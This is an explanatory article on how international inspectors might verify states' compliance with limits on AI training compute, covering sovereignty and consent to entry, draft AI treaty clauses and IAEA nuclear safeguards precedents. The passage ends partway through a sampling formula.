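# State sovereignty and international inspection of AI data centres

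## What AI inspectors would do and why they need a state's permission

International inspection of AI data centres is a proposed way to check whether states keep to agreed limits on advanced AI. An international body would send inspectors into the buildings where companies and governments train and run large AI models, and the inspectors would compare what they find with what the state has declared. No such body exists for AI. If governments create one, its staff would work on states' territory, and each state has the legal authority to decide which foreign officials may enter and what they may do there. That authority is part of sovereignty, a state's supreme authority within its own borders.

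More than one state can have a stake in a single inspection. The host state is where the data centre is located, and the inspected state is the one whose treaty commitments the inspectors are checking. These are usually the same state, but they can differ because a government can build or rent computing capacity abroad. The operator, the company or agency that runs the data centre, may come from a third state.

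### What there is to inspect

A data centre is one or more buildings full of computers, with the power supply, cooling and network links they need. In an AI data centre, specialised chips do most of the computing. Analysts usually measure computing capacity against the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. They convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" so that they can add up the capacity of different chips. During training, the chips adjust a model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) over weeks or months. Afterwards, the same chips or others run the finished model for its users.

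Proposals for inspection focus on hardware because a finished model is a file that someone can copy onto a few drives, while ten thousand chips need a building, a large grid connection and a lot of cooling.

Inspectors would look for different things under different rules. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, a commentary from September 2026, uses the example of a cap on the computation that anyone may use to train a new model. It argues for verification because, if signatories cannot check on each other, each has reason to assume that the others are cheating, and then to cheat as well. This argument is familiar from nuclear arms control.

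A cap of that kind turns on a simple product. The computation in a training run is roughly

number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running.

An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. Ten thousand of them running at 40% of that speed for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds) would do about 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. An inspector who knows how many chips of each type a building holds can therefore work out the most computation they could have done in a month. The inspector would need other evidence to establish whether they did that much and what it was for.

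Counting the chips is the most straightforward part of an inspection. Inspectors could open a sample of servers, read the chips' serial numbers and compare them with the state's declaration and the manufacturer's sales records. The serial numbers matter because a server's casing reveals little about the chips inside, and because inspectors could use them on a later visit to notice that some chips have been removed. A count covers only the building being inspected, so it would not detect chips in a second building that the state never declared.

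Inspectors could also look at how the chips are connected. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange intermediate results, so the operator joins them with fast dedicated links. Running a finished model usually takes much smaller groups of chips. An inspector who traces the cables and switches can therefore judge whether a building is currently suited to large-scale training, although technicians could rewire it after the visit.

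Power use is harder to disguise. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so ten thousand of them draw up to 7 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. If a meter recorded 40 megawatts at a site with that declared inventory, the operator would have to explain the difference. According to the Lowy Institute commentary, early results suggest that patterns of electricity use can also help distinguish training from other computation. The commentary calls for experiments at scale in working facilities, so the method is promising, but inspectors should not rely on it yet. An operator could perhaps blur the pattern by running other work at the same time.

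The last kind of evidence is the operator's logs, which record which jobs ran on which chips, for how long and for which customer. They are the most direct evidence of what the chips were doing, but also the easiest to falsify, because the operator's own software writes them. An inspector would therefore want to compare them with the chip count and the electricity meter. If the logs show 4,000 busy chips in a month when the building drew enough power for 10,000, the logs are incomplete.

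Logs can expose training methods and customers' business, and anyone with deep enough access to a training system might be able to steal the model's weights. The Lowy Institute piece raises the concern that inspectors from a country with leading AI companies could use a visit to spy on rivals' methods. It proposes Australia as a contributor to verification partly because the country has no frontier models of its own. Governments have reason to fear that inspection could be used for espionage, and this fear is a large part of why their permission is hard to get.

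### Why entry needs permission

The usual legal starting point is the *Lotus* case. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas in the Aegean, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected that Turkey had no jurisdiction over a Frenchman's conduct on a French ship outside Turkish waters. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. In September 1927 the judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case in Turkey's favour.

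The judges said that a state has wide freedom to make rules about conduct abroad and to let its own courts apply them, but that it may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. Turkey had tried the officer in Turkey. The result would have been different if Turkish police had gone to Marseille to arrest him.

France would win the case today, because treaties concluded since 1958 allow only the flag state (the state in which the ship is registered) or the accused's own state to prosecute after a collision on the high seas. Many lawyers also think the court gave states too much freedom to make rules for conduct abroad, and governments now generally cite a recognised link, such as territory or nationality, when they make such rules. But hardly anyone disputes the ban on exercising power in another state's territory, which is the part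 of the judgment that matters for inspections.

US controls on AI chips show the difference between making rules about conduct abroad and enforcing them there. In November 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Washington can punish an American company at home for breaking this rule, but the rule does not authorise it to send officials into a foreign data centre to check who is renting computing power.

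Such rules can have considerable reach. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, using data collected up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which the paper uses as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI applications, the US share of value was 56%. Chinese companies operated 5% of total value, probably an underestimate because public information on Chinese projects is thin. These numbers are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of projects, which account for 36% of the value.

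Richardson and colleagues call an operator's nationality a "jurisdictional hook". This hook lets a government demand records from its own companies wherever they work, which may be very useful for verifying a treaty. But the paper also points out that a government can claim jurisdiction over a data centre without controlling it, and that several governments may have claims on the same one. Only the host state can let a foreign official into the building.

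A data centre's operator cannot admit foreign inspectors without the host state's permission. It may show private visitors around, but foreign officials who gather evidence for their government are exercising public power, which only the host state can authorise. Some states enforce this through criminal law. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code, for instance, makes it an offence to perform official acts for a foreign state on Swiss soil without authorisation, even if the host company consents.

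An international inspectorate also needs a state's permission to enter, because its member states can give it only powers they have themselves, and none of them has a right to enter another state without its consent. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not accepted it. If fifty governments agreed to inspections, inspectors would still need a fifty-first country's permission to enter a data centre there.

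### Where a right to enter can come from

A state can consent once, in a treaty, to visits for years ahead. It then owes the inspectors access on the agreed terms, and turning them away breaks a legal obligation. Other governments can cite that breach and act on it. The inspectors still depend on the state for practical matters such as visas, and the state may have kept a right to leave the treaty. But by the time anyone suspects a particular building, governments have already settled whether inspectors may come at all.

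Most proposals for AI inspection are modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 and which is based in Vienna. Its inspectors count and measure nuclear material, check seals and review camera footage to detect whether a state has diverted material that could go into weapons. Their right of access comes from a safeguards agreement between the agency and the state, and more than 180 states have one. Many have added an Additional Protocol, which widens access beyond the nuclear material the state has declared. The agency has no police. When a state obstructs its inspectors, they report to a board of 35 governments, which can refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

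Without a treaty, a state can agree to inspections one visit at a time. American export-control officers work in roughly this way when they check how foreign buyers are using American goods, including chips. They visit with the host government's agreement, and in China they have needed the Ministry of Commerce to arrange the visit. If the host refuses, the United States can block sales to the buyer, but the host has not broken any promise. Such consent is quick to give and commits a government to very little, which would make it a natural way to try out AI inspections, but it is a poor way to catch wrongdoing because the host can decline any visit that would embarrass it.

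The Security Council can also order a state to admit inspectors, as it did with Iraq in 1991, and UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The order then needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Two of those members, the United States and China, could veto inspections of their own data centres, and the United States alone holds an estimated 54% of the world's computing capacity, according to a Synergy Research Group figure cited by Richardson and colleagues. The Council therefore could not realistically compel inspections of the data centres that would matter most to an AI agreement.

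### What exists for AI in late 2026

No treaty gives an international body the right to inspect AI data centres. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Outside auditors need the company's consent to enter, and the accord gives no right of entry to a foreign government or an international inspectorate. In October about 400 scientists called for an international oversight body, which governments would have to set up.

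The talks between the United States and China probably matter more, since an inspectorate would most need the consent of these two governments. They held a first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which differ mainly in that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese government uses "AI". Both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, a further round by or in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but neither quoted passage mentions verification.

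Through an incident channel, the US and China would each learn what the other chose to report, without anyone having to enter a building. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in the same article that the September results may already be close to the most that the relationship allows.

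Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reported. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Data centre inspections would be of limited use here, since the promise concerns how commanders make decisions. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called in general terms for more coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

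There is little sign that the United States or China is moving towards inspections. VOA reported that Trump, while in Shenzhen, said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". That is one analyst's forecast, but nothing that happened in Shenzhen suggests he is wrong.

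The November round of the AI dialogue was separate from the leaders' meeting. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News) reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had scheduled the round for the 27th. It is unclear whether it took place or what came of it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

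## The access that AI verification proposals ask for

Several groups of researchers have worked out what inspectors would need to see to verify an AI agreement, and one group has drafted a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI far more capable than humans. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and think that such AI could cause human extinction. They accept that governments lack the political will to sign the treaty today, and describe its numbers as best guesses. Because the proposal is written as treaty clauses, its omissions are much easier to see than those of a general call for inspections.

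The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. By the proposal's estimate, ten thousand H100s could complete a run of that size in 1.2 days if they ran at a lower numerical precision, which roughly doubles their speed. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would act as the inspectorate and coordinate the checks. Other states could join the treaty but would have no vote on the Council unless its members admitted them.

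### What the draft treaty would open to inspectors

Article V covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. This threshold is low, since three standard eight-chip servers in the same building exceed it. One reason for the threshold is that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned level.

Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state must find every such cluster in its jurisdiction and bring it into a facility declared to the inspectorate. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger building and use them remotely. By the same deadline, the state must submit a register of the chips' locations, types, numbers and connections, with serial numbers where available, and then update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips, even within the country, requires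 14 days' notice and the inspectorate's approval, and inspectors may watch the move.

The 120-day deadline in Article V looks optimistic. Scher and colleagues concede that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and the timetable in their appendix gives states two years to find the smallest ones, so a government that followed it would be in breach of Article V.

Under the proposal, declared facilities must be open to physical inspection. For example, a team might have to be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from at least one airport with scheduled international flights. This would discourage a government from putting its chips somewhere very remote, but it would not limit delays before the team lands.

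Once the chips are in declared facilities, Article VII requires states to accept "continuous on-site verification" of how they use them. The methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, and repeating a declared computation to see whether the result matches. The inspectorate picks the methods and can change them later. This flexibility suits a fast-moving technology, but a state would be consenting to access without knowing what form it will take. The United States or China could veto a later method it disliked, but a state such as Brazil could not.

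The draft is most intrusive for medium-sized training runs, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors representing the United States and China must be physically present and approve each run in writing, and either side can refuse. The state must also give the inspectorate's staff supervised access to all training code and data. If a French company wanted to train a model of this size in Lyon, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to come and sign, unless the run fell under an exemption, such as the one for medical technology. France would have no such power over a run in Texas or Shenzhen. Few governments seem likely to accept this unless they are very frightened of AI.

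Inspectors would also need access to people, because the draft bans some AI research as well, and research can leave few physical traces. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones. The researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This offers some protection against foreign pressure, but an engineer who knows about a secret project is unlikely to mention it in front of an official from the government that runs it. The two countries could also place auditors permanently inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI research groups. The draft lists these measures only as things the checks "could include", so a state could sign without knowing whether it had agreed to permanent foreign auditors.

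Article X provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. Any state in the treaty can request one if there is credible information about dangerous AI work. If the Council agrees by consensus, the host state has 24 hours to grant access. In the meantime, officials from another treaty state may search people and vehicles leaving the site. The host state consents to these searches by joining the treaty. No state can face more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council raises the limit. Because the Council must agree by consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites.

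Some of the suspected sites would have nothing to do with AI. The paper suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre, because smelters use enough electricity to hide a data centre's consumption.

### How much access the other proposals need

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (2024), an early survey by Akash Wasil and colleagues, classed data centre inspections as "access-dependent", meaning that they need the approval of the state under suspicion. Later proposals have tried in different ways to reduce how much approval they need.

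In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months, which would exempt most universities and small companies from checks. They describe six layers of verification and think that each could verify compliance by itself if fully developed. Three of the layers use hardware: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

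Visits by inspectors are not one of the six layers, but somebody would still have to enter the data centre to install the taps and sensors, and the other side would need a way to be sure that nobody had tampered with them since. The paper's comparison lists only intelligence work as something a government might manage unilaterally, although a whistleblower could presumably also get a message abroad. The layers that rely on people could be ready fairly soon. According to the paper, states will probably be able to get around the hardware until researchers have made substantial progress on it.

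Harack, Trager and colleagues propose fewer visits in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University's Martin School. They expect inspectors to confirm at the outset that buildings and hardware comply with the agreement and then return occasionally, with continuous monitoring of the hardware between visits. As a precaution, they also assume that developers will learn to train large models across many scattered sites. Their checks therefore have to cover small data centres as well as large ones, so inspectors might spend less time in each building but have a great many buildings to visit. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data centre computation today, but that a few years of serious work could change that.

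Both groups have doubts about interviews. Harack and colleagues point out that a government could keep investigators away from anyone who had seen a violation, or could staff a secret project with loyalists. Baker and colleagues think the usefulness of interviews depends largely on how well the accomplices can lie.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes starting with national regulators, who could eventually inspect data centres in their own countries without raising any question of sovereignty. An International AI Agency would develop alongside them in five phases. It would carry out trial audits and inspections of data centres only in the last phase, after it had begun to monitor compliance in other ways. This order is politically attractive because governments would have some experience of inspection before they had to admit foreign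 inspectors. But Belfield thinks that building these institutions may take years or decades, and until the last phase other countries would have to rely largely on what each national regulator told them.

Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to their treaty. It begins with declarations and secure communication channels, and the United States and China would test methods for verifying chip use only in the third stage. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 would fit into the early stages.

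### Who picks the inspectors and who lets them in

A state that has agreed to inspections may still object to a particular inspector, perhaps because it suspects the person of being a spy. The draft treaty covers such objections in only one situation.

| Access under the draft treaty | Who would carry it out | The state's say over individuals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continuous checks at declared facilities | Inspectors and devices, by methods the inspectorate chooses | No clause |
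| Approval of medium-sized training runs | American and Chinese inspectors | No clause |
| Interviews and embedded auditors | Americans and Chinese | No clause, but the home state may oversee interviews |
| Challenge inspections | A team of approved inspectors | The inspected state and the requesting state must both approve |

For challenge inspections, the inspectorate would work with states to keep lists of approved people. Inspectors would have 24 hours to gain entry, so the lists would have to be ready well in advance. However, a state could reject every candidate or delay its answer indefinitely, because the proposal sets no minimum number of names and no deadline. The approval rule also cannot be applied when the Council proposes an inspection based on the inspectorate's own analysis, because there is no requesting state to approve the team.

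Another problem arises when the host state is not the inspected state. Suppose that Japan rents a data centre in Malaysia and other governments suspect Japan of a banned training run there. Malaysia has to open the site because it is on Malaysian territory. The right to approve the inspectors belongs to "the Party being inspected", which could mean Japan, Malaysia or both. If Malaysia has not joined the treaty, it does not have to give anyone access.

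Taiwan is a special case because its factories make most of the world's AI chips and China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

The draft has no procedure for approving resident inspectors, although they would be in the building far more often than challenge teams. Since the usual rule is that the host decides who enters, a government could reasonably argue that it had agreed to admit inspectors in general but not every individual the inspectorate might send.

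The draft also has no clause on inspectors' visas, though it mentions visa bans as a penalty for offending states and would have governments give whistleblowers safe-conduct travel documents. The host state would therefore issue inspectors' visas under its ordinary law and at its ordinary speed. This would matter immediately, because the proposed timetable has international staff at the major data centres on the first day. It would matter even more for a challenge inspection. The duty to grant access within 24 hours could be read as requiring visas in that time, but a foreign ministry that wanted to delay the team could argue that the duty covers only access to the site.

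The researchers leave many details to annexes that negotiators would write later. They note that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) works similarly, since each state settles the details of inspections in a separate agreement with the IAEA. Harack and colleagues likewise observe that inspectors' rights tend to appear in the details of each agreement. Researchers can reasonably leave these details out, but negotiators could not, because a reluctant government can use any of them to keep inspectors out.

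### What a state may keep from them

Article VII allows different treatment for data centres that matter to national security, which might include more automated monitoring, stricter security rules for visitors and less physical access for foreign inspectors. The inspectorate would coordinate the arrangements, but there is no test for which sites count as sensitive and no minimum level of access. If states could decide which sites are sensitive, a government that wanted to hide a training run could put it on a military base.

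Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but they insist that someone still has to check their sites. They also worry that states could see different rules for different sites as unfair.

Other clauses bar inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site and, after a challenge inspection, allow them to give the Council only information relevant to the treaty. However, Article X requires the inspectorate to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, without filtering. Any other state would have to assume that its chip register and inspection results would reach both governments' intelligence services.

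How much a state gives away also depends on what the inspectors do. Harack and colleagues argue that someone who merely walks through an AI data centre is very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive, because they would see only the layout, hardware and connections that inspectors come to check anyway. They cite the precedent of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites after long negotiations over the procedure. They also advise governments not to put AI chips next to military equipment. Their argument is fairly persuasive for inspectors who count chips, but much less so for those who read training code and data, as inspectors would for medium-sized runs under the draft treaty.

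Even a chip count has a drawback, because it reveals to other states where a country keeps its computing power. Scher and colleagues list this as an advantage, because states could more easily disable chips kept in a few known places. Article XII would let them do so by sabotage or military attack as a last resort. A government with hostile neighbours may well see the register as a target list. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to object to revealing where their chips are, and they hope special hardware could allow monitoring without disclosing the location.

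### What follows a refusal

Under the draft treaty, if a state withholds training data, the inspectorate can refuse to let the training run go ahead. More generally, if the inspectorate cannot get enough assurance about how a state is using its chips, the state must switch them off. Inspectors, or some other approved method, must then confirm that the chips stay off, which is difficult if the state was already refusing to let inspectors in.

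Article X sets no consequence for refusing a challenge inspection. Another state could complain under the dispute procedure, which gives the accused government 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then find a violation and call for sanctions, but only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves.

States could also act without the Council. Article XII lets them take protective action when they have credible evidence that another state is working towards superintelligence in violation of certain articles. Article X is not one of them, so refusing a challenge inspection would not be enough by itself. Other states would have to argue that the refusal was evidence of such work. The draft has no rule on whether a refusal counts as evidence, although it does presume that anyone who trains a model beyond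 the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

Baker and colleagues suggest in a footnote that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, and could also define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. Making refusal a breach should be easy enough to negotiate. Presuming a real violation is riskier. A mistaken presumption could start a war if the treaty permits military action, and governments also turn inspectors away for other reasons. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspections revealed about his security apparatus to attack his regime.

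Under Belfield's proposal, countries without a regulatory regime certified by the international agency could not import advanced chips, and a state that shut out the agency's inspectors would presumably lose its certificate. Exporters could apply this rule without proving what the state was hiding. The rule could put real pressure on the many countries that buy their chips abroad. It would probably have less effect on China, which is developing its own supply chain, or on the United States, where Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, although Nvidia depends on factories in Taiwan.

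## How states consent to nuclear inspections by the IAEA

The IAEA has already agreed with nearly every government on the kind of details that the AI proposals leave open, so its agreements show how much access states have granted and what they have kept off limits.

According to an IAEA booklet on safeguards, inspections depend on a safeguards agreement, and joining the agency does not by itself oblige a state to accept them. There are three types of agreement, and a state can add an Additional Protocol to any of them. In 2025 the agency applied safeguards in 190 states, according to a summary of its latest annual statement by the Egyptian news site elbalad.news. Of these, 182 had a comprehensive agreement, which covers all their peaceful nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT had voluntary offer agreements, and India, Israel and Pakistan had agreements limited to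 particular items. Inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 checks that year at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations.

### Agreements on particular items

The oldest type of agreement covers only the items it lists. The IAEA's first safeguards rules, from 1961, dealt with small reactors. In 1965 the agency's board approved a revised system, which specialists still call INFCIRC/66, short for "Information Circular 66".

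A country typically signs an agreement covering only specific items when it buys a reactor and the seller insists on inspections. The buyer reports on the reactor, its fuel and any plutonium it produces, and promises not to use them for any military purpose. Inspectors may visit those items, usually with at least a week's notice, or at any time if the quantities are large. They may not inspect anything else in the country. In Israel, for example, they visit a small research reactor at Soreq but not the reactor at Dimona, where most experts believe Israel made plutonium for nuclear weapons.

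A country that exports AI chips could similarly demand a right to count the chips it has sold. This would be fairly easy to negotiate because the buyer wants the chips. But the inspectors would have no right to look at another supplier's chips, even in the same data centre.

### Comprehensive agreements

The NPT, which came into force in 1970, obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. The IAEA negotiates each state's safeguards agreement from a model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The model covers material on a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. Similar wording in an AI treaty would bind both governments if Japan rented a data centre in Malaysia, provided both had signed.

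The state declares how much nuclear material it has, where it is and the design of the facilities that handle it, and then reports every change. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a design is especially sensitive, the state can have inspectors study it on the state's own premises instead of sending it to Vienna. The same rule could work for AI training code, which a company might show to inspectors but would be reluctant to send to them.

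The agency must also keep what it learns confidential. It may give its board specific information about a state when its duties require this, but it may not otherwise pass information from inspections to other governments. The inspectorate in the draft AI treaty would instead give everything it learns to the United States and China. Governments that accepted the nuclear rules would have good reason to reject that clause.

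Even a comprehensive agreement leaves some nuclear material outside inspection. Safeguards do not apply to uranium in mines or ore-processing plants. A state may also withdraw material for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. It must agree with the agency on how long the exemption lasts and how to report on the material, and must disclose the total quantity and composition. But the agency has no right to approve the military activity or learn classified details about it. *International Safeguards*, a set of course notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls this exemption a loophole that no state has used. Brazil and Australia, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have begun discussing such arrangements with the agency.

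Under an AI treaty with the same exemption, a government could move chips into a military programme, report how many it had moved and then keep inspectors away from them. That would be a large gap, but the inspectorate would know how many chips were exempt. The draft treaty's clause on national security sites does not guarantee that the inspectorate would know this number.

### What the nuclear-weapon states offer

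The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, and the NPT does not require them to accept any safeguards. All five volunteered to accept some, largely for political reasons. During the NPT negotiations, West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries complained that inspections would burden their nuclear companies but not American competitors. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson responded by offering to open American civil nuclear facilities to inspection, except those with direct national security significance. The other four states made their own offers later. China's agreement took effect in 1989, three years before it joined the NPT.

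Under a voluntary offer agreement, the state lists the civil facilities it is willing to open, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. The rules on reporting, access and notice at those facilities are largely the same as under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Military sites and any civil sites the state leaves off its list stay closed to inspectors. The state can also withdraw material from safeguards under the terms of its agreement.

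The IAEA therefore inspects very little in the five nuclear-weapon states. In 2024 it drew conclusions about a total of only ten selected facilities there, according to a table published by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. The IAEA's summary for 2024 gives a worldwide total of more than 1,300 facilities and other locations. The low number is partly the agency's choice, because its budget is limited and inspecting an American power station does nothing to stop another country from getting nuclear weapons.

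France is subject to more inspection than the table shows, because European Union inspectors check its civil nuclear material under the separate Euratom treaty. Nuclear-weapon states can evidently accept foreign inspectors in civil plants, but they have never given the IAEA a general right to enter their weapons facilities.

### The Additional Protocol

Inspections under a comprehensive agreement did not uncover Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before the Gulf War of 1991. Inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared uranium at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, while Iraqi scientists worked on the weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same centre. Pre-war estimates had put Iraq at least four or five years from having enough material for a bomb. After the war, David Kay, who had led IAEA inspections in Iraq, told the US Senate that the country had been only 12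 to 18 months away.

In May 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which an IAEA account of the reform describes as a way to provide assurance about undeclared activities as well as declared ones. A state that accepts it declares much more, including:

- research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it involves no nuclear material;
- the use of every building on a nuclear site;
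- uranium mines, and factories that make specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts;
- exports of such equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years.

Inspectors also gain "complementary access" to check that nothing is missing from these declarations. They can go to any place on a declared nuclear site, to the mines and factories the state has listed, and to other locations the agency specifies. The notice period is 24 hours for a location specified by the agency and two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances, for certain inspections of declared facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*.

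The agency still cannot search the country freely. It must normally put its question to the state first and give it a chance to explain. At a location the state has not declared, inspectors may at first only take environmental samples, such as dust wiped from a wall. They can look more closely if the samples do not settle the matter. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means. It can also ask for managed access to protect secrets.

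Samples can still be very revealing. In 2019 and 2020, inspectors used complementary access at three undeclared locations in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at each, the IAEA's director general told its board in June 2025.

The Additional Protocol is voluntary. By mid-2025, according to an IAEA status report, 144 states had one in force, 138 of them alongside a comprehensive agreement. The other six are the five nuclear-weapon states and India. The American version lets the United States refuse access to activities of direct national security significance, but it still took 11 years to enter into force. The United States signed it in 1998, the US State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) recommended that the president send it to the Senate, and it took effect in 2009.

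### Kinds of visit and the limits of special inspections

A comprehensive agreement provides for three kinds of inspection, and the Additional Protocol adds complementary access.

| Visit | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ad hoc inspection | Check the state's first inventory, later changes to it, and material entering or leaving the country | Places where the first inventory or earlier inspections indicate nuclear material | One week, or 24 hours for imports and exports |
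| Routine inspection | Compare the state's reports with the plant's records and the material itself | Agreed "strategic points" in the plant, and its records | One week, or 24 hours where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%; some visits without notice |
| Special inspection | Fill a gap when the state's information is inadequate | Additional places, in agreement with the state | As soon as possible after the two sides have consulted |
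| Complementary access | Look for undeclared activities and resolve inconsistencies | Declared sites and other locations the agency specifies | 24 hours, or two hours during a visit to the same site |

Inspectors also visit plants to check them against the designs the state submitted. According to a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, these visits are partly meant to confirm that nobody has misused the facility.

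In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, the board confirmed that special inspections could extend to undeclared places, such as a hidden plant. However, the model agreement allows access to additional places only "in agreement with the State". If the state disagrees, either side can take the matter to arbitration, which could last months. When action is essential and urgent, the board can call on the state to act immediately, even during a dispute. If the state still refuses, the board can find that the agency is unable to rule out diversion and report this to the UN Security Council.

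None of these steps can get inspectors into a site without the state's cooperation, because they need the state to let them in and guarantee their safety. Special inspections have therefore been very rare. Romania invited one in 1992 to clarify nuclear activities under its former communist government, and North Korea refused one in 1993.

### One routine inspection from declaration to conclusion

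Suppose a state is building a plant to make reactor fuel from uranium enriched to 4%, meaning that 4% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Before the plant opens, the state sends the IAEA its design, and inspectors visit to check it. The state and the IAEA then agree on the strategic points where inspectors can see and measure the material.

From then on, the operator records every delivery and shipment, and the state reports the changes each month. Once a year the plant stops work and measures everything it holds. The state sends the agency an itemised list of the material. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), such a list gives the material's type, quantity, exact location and form (powder or pellets, for example), and any changes since the last report.

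The agency gives a week's notice and sends inspectors for the annual stocktaking. They first check the books with a simple sum:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If the plant began with 8,000 kg of uranium, received 50,000 kg and shipped 50,000 kg, it should have 8,000 kg left. If it measures 7,985 kg, 15 kg is unaccounted for. Such a gap can arise because scales and laboratory tests are never perfect and some uranium sticks to the equipment. With a typical error of 0.3% of the year's throughput, even a difference of 150 kg would be unremarkable.

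The agency's concern is a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb. For low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment first, this is 75 kg of uranium-235, or 1,875 kg of uranium at 4% enrichment. If the plant keeps its stock in 400 drums of about 20 kg each, someone would have to empty about 94 of them to take that much.

Inspectors do not need to open all 400 drums to detect this. If N is the number of drums, d the number that a cheat would have to empty and β the acceptable chance of missing all of them, the number to check is about

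n = N × (1 − β^(1/d)).

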